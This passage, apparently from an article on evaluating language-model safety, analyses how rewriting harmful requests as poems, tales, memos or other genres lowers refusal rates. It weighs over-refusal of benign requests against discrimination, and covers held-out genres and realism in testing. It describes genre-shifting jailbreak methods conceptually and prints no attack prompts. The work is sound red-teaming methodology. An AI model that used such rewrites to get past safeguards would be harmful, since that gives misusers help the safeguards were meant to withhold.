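If the model had only become less cautious, its refusals of benign requests would have fallen almost to zero. They stayed at 6%, so the harmful requests must have come to look more like harmless ones. The last row describes a model that appears safer in the genre but is no better at recognising harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate on harmful poems could be a case of this.

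The distinction affects the remedy. If the model has only become less cautious in a genre, a developer could restore both original refusal rates by making it stricter there. If it has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, it needs to improve at that, because with a d′ of 1.9 it would have to refuse about 46% of benign requests to refuse 96% of harmful ones again.

The calculation assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which one pair of rates cannot confirm. It also fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Unclear replies need their own category because they are neither refusals nor answers. If the benign counterparts were easy to recognize as harmless, any model would look good at telling the two groups apart.

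### Public and held-out genres

Developers can train on published rewrites, such as those for the five humanities genres, but withholding rewrites makes the results harder to check. Icaro Lab withheld the prompts and replies from an earlier study of narrative, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), because they were harmful. Panda and Rai offer their materials to verified researchers on request.

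Testers can publish some genres, keep others private and compare progress on the two. Suppose an older model complied with 38% of requests in both a public genre and a private one, and its successor complies with 5% in the public genre and 33% in the private one. Most of the improvement is then specific to the public genre. If the successor complied with 5% in both, it would be much more likely to have learned to recognise the requests themselves. The fine-tuning experiments by Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect the first, less favourable result, since refusals in a matching style protected a model better than refusals in mixed styles.

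The held-out genres should differ substantially from the public ones. A model trained to refuse harmful sonnets may also refuse harmful ballads but still fail to refuse harmful memos. The tester should also change the accompanying task, because a model might recognise a familiar instruction even when the genre is new.

A claim about genres in general requires a sample of genres as well as requests. Testing 500 requests in one genre gives a precise estimate for that genre but almost no information about any other. Luo and colleagues used 12 subgenres and had the rewriter imitate a new selection of published passages for each prompt, so no single passage could explain the result. But all 12 subgenres came from one fan fiction archive, so they would not support a conclusion about official or scholarly writing.

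### Realistic and contrived presentations

The choice of genres and styles should depend on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to misuse a model can choose any genre or style that works, so a test of resistance to attack can fairly include unusual ones, such as a request for a ruling on a theological debate. A test that estimates safety in ordinary use should include the ways people actually write to chatbots, such as in slang, in bureaucratic language or in distress.

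Galisai and colleagues argue that realistic misuse may involve hiding harmful intent in translation, literary commentary or institutional language. This is plausible, but their rewrites combine unusual language with elaborate instructions, and the high rates measure how well such prompts can work, not how often people send them. A plain memo with no added task would better test institutional language as people use it.

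Realism also depends on who writes the text. Nieth and colleagues found that language models' imitations of registers differ from human usage, so a model's response to a model-written memo may not predict its response to a real one. Said and Sani had native speakers write the Hausa requests instead of using machine translation. A study of genre could have people write a subset of the requests in each genre and test whether the gap is the same as for the machine-written versions. If the gap is much smaller for the human-written requests, then part of the gap in the machine-written versions is due to how the model writes, not only to the genre.
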